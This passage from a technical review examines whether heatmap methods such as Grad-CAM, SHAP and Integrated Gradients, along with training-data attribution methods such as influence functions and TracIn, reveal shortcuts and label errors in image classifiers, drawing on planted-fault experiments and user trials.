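| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

Models A and B have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. Model C has an attribution of zero, although it is the most sensitive of the three. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, so it does not measure how a model behaves near the input.

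The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and that the models are flexible enough to take any simple shape, as moderately large neural networks are. Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the attributions does better than guessing in the worst case. For example, if a rule detects every sensitive model at least 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some insensitive model. This applies directly to detecting shortcuts, such as testing whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease.

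Since this is a statement about the worst case, trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, also performed close to chance on the three image datasets. These tests were about single pixels, while a developer who looks at a heatmap usually wants to know about a whole object. However, the theorem also holds for groups of features.

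The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which the paper neither names nor tests. Grad-CAM has no baseline, and its values generally don't add up to a difference between two outputs, partly because it discards the negative ones. It also scores cells of a feature map, not features of the input. In networks with suitable final layers, CAM and HiResCAM come closer to completeness, because their values add up to the raw score apart from a constant. But the layer after the feature maps is linear in those networks, and attributions can be exact for linear models, so the difficulty is in tracing a cell back to the pixels that influenced it.

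The fact that the theorem doesn't cover a method is no evidence that the method works, as the results for SmoothGrad and LIME show. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. They prove that this is reliable with enough runs if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to determine, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. The number is so high because the test has to allow for any combination of changes to the ten pixels. Checking whether one particular change matters, such as painting over the television in a photograph of a living room, takes only two runs.

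## Whether heatmaps reveal bad training data: case reports and planted faults

A heatmap with some misplaced heat could still help a developer find a fault in the training data, as long as enough of the heat falls on the relevant feature, such as a television or a watermark. Several published cases suggest this happens. Experiments with planted faults are less encouraging, mainly because their results also include the faults that people miss.

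### Faults that heatmaps helped to find

Selvaraju and colleagues describe one success in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new network got 90% right on what they call a more balanced test set. They don't make clear whether the 82% comes from the same set, so the eight-point gain is uncertain.

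In medicine, a network's shortcut is often to identify the hospital an image came from, and any mark that reveals the hospital can make this possible. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. In an earlier version, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system than in another, so a rule that ignored the image and used only each system's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two systems' combined test set. The networks exploited the difference in rates more as it grew.

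Explanation methods have exposed some of these marks. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used them to show that recent COVID-19 classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these factors included left-right markers, written annotations and image borders. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to show all of these details. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, along with some suspect features. Finer, plain gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

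In the third case, nobody seems to have suspected the fault beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class's score among the pixels by passing it back through the model layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. One classifier was of an older kind that uses Fisher vectors instead of a neural network. For some horse photographs, its LRP maps were hottest in the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

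Looking at maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvalues of a table of similarities.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate well-separated groups, and inspect those groups.

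SpRAy found four ways in which the classifier recognised horses. Two of them relied on the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. SpRAy also found a new fault in a different model, a neural network. The researchers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, as the network required, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the output.

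### What case reports leave out

These findings are convincing because the researchers confirmed them without relying on the heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues counted men and women, and Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the tag and changed the padding. But reported successes can't show how often heatmaps work, because a developer who sees nothing odd in the maps and releases the model has no reason to write a paper about a shortcut the maps missed.

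The aeroplane padding is a rare documented case of people missing a fault when inspecting heatmaps. The researchers were experts looking for this kind of problem, and they had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing it. If they hadn't used SpRAy, they would have reported the horse tag as a success and not mentioned the padding.

Case reports also tend to leave out false alarms, where a heatmap suggested a fault that didn't exist and led someone to collect unnecessary data. The faults they describe may be unusually easy to recognise. For example, a source tag is small, separate from the horse and obviously unrelated to it. But a difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners has no particular location in the image, so it is hard to see how a heatmap would single it out.

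Researchers can measure misses and false alarms if they plant the faults themselves.

### Planted backgrounds and flipped labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 heatmap methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and variants of LRP. Their first planted fault was a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they tested the network on the backgrounds alone, it predicted the matching class 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

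They checked whether the heatmaps showed this by comparing them with two versions of an ideal map. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual patterns in two pictures and is 1 if the pictures are identical. Maps of random noise scored almost exactly 0.

The first ideal map puts all the heat on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. The second ideal map also leaves the animal blank, but it weights the background by the heat the same method produces when the animal is absent. Scores against this map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but the comparison is lenient because it partly compares a method with its own output. Still, most of the methods highlighted the background, and a developer who saw those maps would have had good reason to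 be suspicious.

The second fault was label errors. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, trained the network again, and computed heatmaps for mislabelled training images. They compared these with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so the map of a mislabelled bird would look much the same as if the label had been right.

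This isn't surprising. If the network ignored the wrong label and still predicted "bird", its map would look normal. If it memorised the label, it had to recognise that particular photograph, and the bird is an obvious feature to recognise it by, so the map could look normal then too. A heatmap shows which parts of the picture the network relied on, and the labelling error isn't in the picture. Confidence scores are better for finding wrong labels, at least when the network hasn't memorised them.

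Two further tests concerned problems outside the training data. One repeated the parameter-randomisation check from 2018, with similar results. In the other, the researchers gave networks kinds of pictures that were absent from their training data. For small pictures of clothes, they compared plain-gradient maps from a network trained on clothes with maps from one trained on handwritten digits. The maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

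### What 54 people did with the maps

The same study included a trial with 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

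| Model | Were its predictions visibly wrong? | Participants' response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | Median rating of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods |
| Each breed on its own planted background | No | Median rating of 2, 2 and 3 |
| All training labels random | Yes | Median rating of 1 or 2 |
| Last layer randomised | Yes | Rejected the model |
| Breeds the model had never trained on | Yes | Did not recommend the model |

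Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions and made little use of the heatmaps. Participants reported doing this for the last three models in the table. This was sensible, because a tester who sees a pug labelled "Saint Bernard" can reject the model without a heatmap.

The planted backgrounds are a better test of the maps, because the model did well on test pictures with the same backgrounds as the training pictures. With each of the three methods, most participants noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected. The median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the faulty one with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but was 3 for both models with Integrated Gradients. The heatmaps partly succeeded, though some participants still recommended the faulty model. The trial had no group that saw only the pictures and predictions, so some of the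 suspicion may have come from the odd backgrounds.

The trial doesn't show whether people can use heatmaps to find individual label errors. It used a model trained on entirely random labels, and only the SSIM comparison covered the case where 10% of labels were flipped. Finding errors in a mostly correct dataset is much harder for a developer, because most of the model's predictions look right.

The researchers also point out that participants could judge the predictions because they knew what dogs look like. People without medical training would have had less knowledge to help them judge predictions about X-rays.

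### Three planted faults and three measures

In the first study, the researchers knew which fault they were looking for. A developer often doesn't, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried to separate the two situations. They trained networks to estimate the age group of a patient from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each dataset, they planted one of three faults in the training images of a single class:

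- **Tag:** a short piece of text. On the hand X-rays it was the hospital tag "MGH", which they added to the images of children before puberty.
- **Stripe:** a conspicuous pair of vertical stripes.
- **Blur:** a slight blurring of the background, which is hard to see.

To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the fault to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these predictions changed to the planted class. For a sound network, the share that changed had to be below 10% for every class and all three faults.

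They then computed heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and compared them by SSIM in three ways.

| Measure | Which maps it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | The faulty network's maps of images with the fault, and an ideal map that marks only the fault | The maps show the fault |
| Unknown fault | The faulty and the sound network's maps of clean images | Nothing looks unusual about the faulty network |
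| False alarm | The faulty and the sound network's maps of images with the fault | A sound network looks faulty |

The unknown-fault measure simulates the case where a developer has no images with the tag, or doesn't think to choose any. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The next table gives the range across the three datasets, with Guided Backpropagation listed separately because its results are so different from the other methods'.

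| Measure | Tag, other three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown fault | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

When an image contained a visible fault, the maps usually marked it. The paper reports similar findings for the stripe, with known-fault values of 0.59 to 0.89 on the hand X-rays. The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. A second set of figures in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, which seems to contradict the first set, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues note that Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and others had also found in 2021 that heatmaps were ineffective for faults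 that people can't see.

The evidence about unknown faults is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and the sound network's maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, which is weak or barely above weak on the researchers' scale. The maps of clean images did differ, so there may have been something to notice. But two sound networks can also have different maps, and a value of 0.4 can't be interpreted without knowing how similar those maps are, which the paper doesn't report. The developer in the scenario also has only one network, so there is nothing to compare its maps with.

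The results on false alarms are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the fault-free network's maps with the ideal map for the tag. If a highlighted tag were good evidence of a shortcut, the faulty network's maps would match the ideal map much more closely than the fault-free network's maps do.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty / sound | Knee X-rays, faulty / sound | Dogs, faulty / sound |
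|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The faulty network scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but often by very little. The exception was plain gradients on the dog pictures, which matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A developer who sees heat on a hospital tag therefore has to find out whether the prediction depends on the tag. Otherwise, the hospital may spend months collecting X-rays without tags, even though the network never used the tags.

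### Warned and unwarned participants

The 2022 paper also reports a larger trial with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on a shortcut.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and others saw only the predictions. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag". The user defines the concept by collecting example pictures. The rest saw the training images that most influenced each prediction. The table shows median ratings.

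| What participants saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led people to clearly reject the faulty model unless they had been warned, and of those who had, only the people using TCAV rejected it. TCAV has an advantage here because it can name the tag, but someone must first think to test for tags. When the researchers tested TCAV separately, it detected the tag and the stripe if they had included these among the concepts, but it missed the blur even when they had included it.

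The heatmaps helped somewhat. People who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions didn't rate it lower. But a median of 3 means the typical participant was undecided, and a tester who is undecided about a faulty model may well approve it.

The warning did not change the median rating given by people with heatmaps. This is a little surprising, because nudges helped in the sessions with planted bird faults. But those participants had better tools and more time with the model. A general warning may not help much if people see only a few maps and have no way to test a suspicion.

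### Information that people can't see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these results are too pessimistic about heatmaps, partly because of how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. They tested the three measures on invented heatmaps for a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted fault. In the first set, which was ideal, the faulty network's maps marked the stripe and the fault-free network's maps marked the shape. The second set added noise to these maps, and the third was only noise.

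| Invented heatmaps | Known fault | Unknown fault | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

The first three measures barely distinguish perfect heatmaps from worthless ones. This is a serious objection to SSIM, but it may not apply fully to the earlier experiments, because random noise had an SSIM close to 0 in both studies by Adebayo and colleagues. SSIM seems to behave very differently depending on the pictures, which is a reason not to rely too much on one scale for "weak" and "high" similarity.

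The last column is Cardozo and colleagues' alternative. They replace the human viewer with a second program, which receives a heatmap and has to determine whether it comes from a faulty or a sound network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of maps that this program gets right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For a perfectly trained program, the average loss in bits would be

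loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. D is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The researchers found that real programs usually fall short of this ideal, which makes the loss hard to interpret, so they report accuracy instead.

For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the program on the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those of the remaining 60. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, and the images were computer-drawn shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. "Clean images" in the table are fault-free images from classes that the fault didn't affect in training.

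| Planted fault | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the program could almost always recognise a faulty network from a single heatmap, even when the image gave no hint of the fault. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign in these maps, so the result doesn't contradict the human trials. Heatmaps can contain a lot of information about a shortcut that people can't see, just as two maps can look alike but rank their pixels in unrelated orders.

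It is less clear that a developer could use this information. The program had learned from 140 networks, each labeled as faulty or not, and half of them had the same fault. The test networks were new, but the program had already learned from examples of the fault, whereas the source tag on the horse photographs had been unknown. A developer has one network and no collection of faulty ones to train such a program on. The program was also highly accurate on clean images, so it must have used something other than heat on the fault, because ideal maps of those images would be the same for both kinds of network. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut also changes how a network handles unrelated classes. It is hard to say whether this would happen with photographs or X-rays.

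SpRAy is a more practical way to use information in heatmaps that people can't see. It needs only one network and no list of known faults, and it found the aeroplane padding in maps that experts had already looked through. It groups similar heatmaps, but a person still has to work out what each group has in common.

### Direct tests of Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM in either of their two planted-fault studies, and neither did Cardozo and colleagues. Most of the methods they tested score individual pixels. Grad-CAM's grid is coarser, so a small tag could disappear or light up an area much larger than itself. The results are a reason for caution with Grad-CAM, but they don't show how well it would have performed.

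Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested Grad-CAM on a new version of the doctor-and-nurse problem. They collected pictures with known numbers of men and women in each job and trained five versions of AlexNet, ranging from one trained only on male doctors and female nurses to one trained only on female doctors and male nurses. For each network, they examined 200 heatmaps by hand and counted those that significantly highlighted the face, the head, the hair or headwear typical of one sex. The table shows the results for three of the five networks.

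| Doctors in the training data | Accuracy on male doctors | Accuracy on female doctors | Maps that suggest bias (of 200) | Wrong predictions among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 81.0% | 62.8% | 38 | 19 |
| Half men, half women | 79.4% | 82.2% | 32 | 7 |
| Women only | 66.7% | 86.0% | 38 | 14 |

The number of suspicious maps is almost useless as a sign of bias. It was 38 for the two completely one-sided networks and 32 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who found 38 such maps could not tell whether that was a lot without a balanced network for comparison.

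There are at least two possible reasons why the balanced network had so many. It may have used faces without favouring either sex, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted faces that didn't affect the network's prediction. AlexNet, like VGG, ends in several fully connected layers, so the proofs about Grad-CAM's accuracy don't cover it.

The errors were more informative. When a map suggested bias, the network trained without female doctors was wrong half the time, and the balanced one about a fifth of the time. Tong and Kagal tried to build a measure of bias from such differences between groups, but it requires someone to examine many more maps. They conclude that a developer who suspects only one attribute, such as sex, should label it by hand and compare the accuracy for men and women. In their table, the gap between male and female doctors is obvious in the accuracy figures but barely visible in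 the number of maps.

Grad-CAM is more helpful when several attributes might be involved, because one map can highlight any of them. Tong and Kagal trained another network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using a training set where the basketball players were mostly men and mostly wore red. Most of the heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts instead of the face, so a developer would know to look into clothing first.

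Selvaraju and colleagues had a badly unbalanced dataset and guessed the cause correctly, but their heatmaps alone were weak evidence. A classifier trained on balanced data would probably also have produced some heatmaps that highlighted faces, and a developer who trusted those would have looked for a bias that wasn't there.

### Heat on an empty corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) provides a more favourable test. The textbook includes working code and, according to its preface, was written largely by an AI model. In the test, a small network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 CIFAR-10 training images per class. A second network trained on the same images, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car picture.

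| Network | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on test images with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Faulty | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The faulty network had learned that a white square means "car". The book then checks how often the hottest point of a heatmap falls inside the corner where the square would be, an area covering about 2.4% of the picture.

| Network and images | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
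|---|---|---|
| Sound network, images with the square | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty network, images with the square | 96% | 100% |
| Faulty network, clean images | 56% | 92% |

In the first two rows, Grad-CAM found the shortcut every time and raised no false alarms, even though the sound network's images also contained the square. However, the planted fault was easy to detect because the square was bright, always in the same place and well away from the centre of the picture.

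The last row is harder to interpret. In 92% of the clean images, Grad-CAM's hottest point was in a corner with no square in it.

Birchfield counts this as a success. On this reading, the network has learned to use the corner whatever the picture shows, and Grad-CAM reveals this even when the square is missing. That would be valuable, because Adebayo and colleagues expected heatmaps to fail in this situation, where the developer doesn't know about the fault and has no images that contain it. Most people would be curious about a row of heatmaps that all highlight an empty corner. The fall in accuracy to 63% also supports this reading, since it shows that the square's absence affects many predictions.

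The other reading is that the heat is in the wrong place. A developer normally uses a heatmap to find out what led to a particular prediction, and an empty corner contains no sign of a car. If one of the network's feature maps detects white squares, its single weight will be large, and even a faint response in an empty corner could become the hottest point. The heat would be as misleading as it was in the networks with an inaccessible region.

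The figures don't show which reading is right. They give the location of the hottest point but not how hot it is, and in a nearly blank map the hottest point may mean very little. The book also doesn't separate clean cats from clean cars, which matters because a missing square is a legitimate reason for this network to predict "cat" but not "car". It gives no figure for the sound network on clean images either, so we can't rule out that this corner attracts some heat anyway.

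Both readings may be partly true, but the first matters more to someone looking for bad training data. The network had a fault involving that corner, and the heatmaps highlighted the corner. But they wouldn't have shown the developer what to look for there, or whether the corner influenced the prediction for a given clean picture. A simple check would be to replace the corner of a clean picture with a patch from another clean picture and see whether the score changes. If it stays the same, the corner's contents had little to do with the prediction, however bright the corner looks on the heatmap.

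## Tracing errors to training examples and testing suspected causes

When a classifier mistakes a kitchen with stools for a dining room, a heatmap may highlight the stools, but it can't show which training images led the network to connect stools with dining rooms. Training data attribution tries to identify those images. In its standard form, a training example's score is how much the loss on a test picture would change if the network were retrained without that example. If the loss falls, the example was making the prediction for that picture worse.

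Measuring this directly for every image in ImageNet would take about 1.3 million training runs, so practical methods estimate it.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. An influence function describes how the trained weights would shift if one example counted very slightly more or less. Extending that small shift to full removal gives an estimate without any retraining:

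1. Compute the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the network's weights, ∇L(z).
2. Multiply it by the inverse of the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian measures how firmly the training set holds the weights in place. Dividing by the number of examples n gives the estimated shift in the weights.
3. Multiply that shift by the gradient of the test picture's loss.

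change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the example was helpful, because removing it would raise the loss.

We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model with one parameter, θ, which training sets to the average of ten values. If eight of the values are 0 and two are 10, θ is 2. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for one of the tens is 2 − 10 = −8, so the estimated shift in θ from removing that ten is −8/10 = −0.8. The actual shift is −0.89, because the other nine values average 1.11.

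The theory is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neither is generally true of deep networks. The Hessian is also very large. For a network with 11 million weights, about the size of a small ResNet, it would have over 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by approximating its effect on one gradient at a time.

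On handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple linear classifier. For a small convolutional network, the comparison used continued training from the existing weights after each example was removed. This leaves open how well the estimates predict the result of retraining from scratch, which is what a developer would normally do after cleaning a dataset.

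### TracIn and self-influence

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which needs no Hessian because it follows the training run that took place instead of removing examples. It credits each training example with the changes in the test picture's loss that occurred when the network trained on that example. If the network trains on one example at a time, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

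For a small training step of size η, the fall in the test loss is approximately η times the product of the two gradients. Recording every step would be impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, wₜ) · ∇L(test, wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t. Networks normally train on batches of many examples, and the 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls the assumption that they train on one example at a time unrealistic. But the approximation for small steps seems sound. In a test on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

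Researchers often compute the gradients only for the last layer. Each product is then the similarity of the two images' features multiplied by the similarity of the network's errors on them. Suppose the network assigns the misclassified kitchen image probabilities of 0.6 for "dining room", 0.3 for "kitchen" and 0.1 for "living room". Subtracting 1 from the probability of the recorded label, "kitchen", as in the gradient of the loss, gives an error of (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). The table compares this error with the errors on three invented training images, assuming that their features are equally similar to the kitchen image's and that there is only one checkpoint.

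| Training image | Recorded label | Probabilities (dining room, kitchen, living room) | Score for the misclassified kitchen | Score for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with stools | Kitchen | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen with stools | Dining room (wrong) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.57 | 0.42 |
| Typical dining room | Dining room | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.0006 |

The first image helps the network recognise the misclassified kitchen, and the second, which is mislabelled, hinders it. Neither a heatmap nor a confidence score shows how one image affects the network's prediction for another.

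The last column is self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. Mislabelled images tend to score high because they are unusual and the network can fit them only by learning from them directly. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving 10% of the images the wrong label that a trained network scored highest. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence contained more than 80% of the errors. Influence functions and a third attribution method found less than half. A reviewer who checked those 10,000 high-scoring images would find about 4,000 errors, four times as many as in a random sample of that size.

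It is less clear that self-influence beats the simpler confidence scores. With last-layer gradients, which Pruthi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, self-influence is the squared size of the network's error, weighted by the size of the image's features and summed over checkpoints. It is therefore related to the average self-confidence in dataset cartography and has the same weakness. In the table, the correctly labelled kitchen has a higher self-influence than the mislabelled one. The paper compares TracIn only with other attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether a builder who already records confidence during training would gain anything from adding self-influence.

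### Why scores for single examples are unreliable

The typical dining room in the table has almost no influence because the network already fits it. Late in training, the same is true of living rooms with televisions. The network may have learned the shortcut from hundreds of them, but once it predicts them all correctly, their gradients are tiny. Using earlier checkpoints helps. Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative, and that different checkpoints exposed errors in different classes. Many of the errors exposed by early checkpoints were deer and frogs, while later checkpoints exposed more trucks.

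A few outliers can dominate the scores. The product of gradients is large for almost any test picture when the training image has a very large gradient, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this leads to overestimates of such examples' influence. The builder may then see the same few odd photographs for every error. Dividing by the length of the gradients prevents this but also discards information about the size of the effect, so removing a top-ranked image might make no difference.

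Removing one image among many usually has a tiny effect that is easily lost in the noise of training. Pruthi and colleagues ran into this problem with influence functions on handwritten digits. The scores were so noisy, and training sometimes so unstable, that they had to use smaller steps and larger batches, which made the method slow. Near-copies make the effect of removing one image even smaller. If a dataset has ten photographs of the same kitchen, removing any one changes little, even if the ten together caused the error.

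In the 2022 trial by Adebayo and colleagues, lists of influential training images didn't help people tell the faulty model from the sound one.

### Groups of training examples

When a model seems to rely on a shortcut, we can ask how it would behave without a whole group of images, such as all the living rooms with televisions. The simplest estimate adds up the scores of the individual images, but this works badly for large groups because each score is calculated as if the rest of the data stayed in place. The error grows as more of the data is removed. In the model with ten values, removing both tens gives an estimated shift of −1.6, while the true shift is −2. If five of the ten values were tens, the estimate for removing all five would be −2.5, while the true shift would be −5.

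*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction to group influence estimates that accounts for how the members of a group interact. In linear models, which are the easy case, the correction brought the estimates closer to the true effects for groups of various kinds and sizes.

TracIn scores are simpler to add up, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* describes a version of TracIn for whole datasets. But the sum only measures how much the group contributed to the fall in loss during training. It doesn't show what would happen if the network were trained without the group, because the network might learn the same thing from other images.

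None of these methods defines which images belong in a group. A builder who already suspects that images of televisions cause the error can find those images and retrain without them. This takes one training run per group, or a few to average out random variation, and is more reliable than any estimate. Attribution is more useful when the builder doesn't yet suspect a cause and wants to know what the most influential images have in common.

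### Training Feature Attribution

Even with the right training images in view, someone has to notice the relevant feature. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) traced the predictions of text classifiers back to training examples. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, go a step further for images by drawing a heatmap on the training image instead of the test image:

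1. Choose a test picture and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the network's weights.
2. Do the same for every training image, and score each by the cosine similarity of the two gradients: their product divided by both their lengths. The score runs from −1 (most harmful) to 1 (most helpful).
3. Pick a high- or low-scoring training image and compute how the score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly.
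4. Smooth the resulting map with SmoothGrad.

The map depends on both the training image and the test image. When a training image contained a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person if the test image showed a person, and the dog if it showed a dog.

In the main demonstration, Bacha and George planted a shortcut in the training data. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using training pictures of sheep with a red square in the bottom right corner. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the animal, which would have given a builder no reason to suspect the data. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

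This is an advantage over an ordinary heatmap, because something missing from the test picture caused the error. But this is only one example, and Grad-CAM doesn't always fail this way. In Birchfield's test with a white square, Grad-CAM's hottest point was usually in the empty corner. Tests on many networks and faults would be needed to establish how often each method gives the builder a usable clue.

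Bacha and George ran a larger test with images of dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They varied the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the hottest pixels in the training images lay on the patch. The increase in hot pixels on the patch may be partly because more of the selected training images had a patch to highlight. The test ships also had the patch, so an ordinary heatmap of a test ship might have revealed it too.

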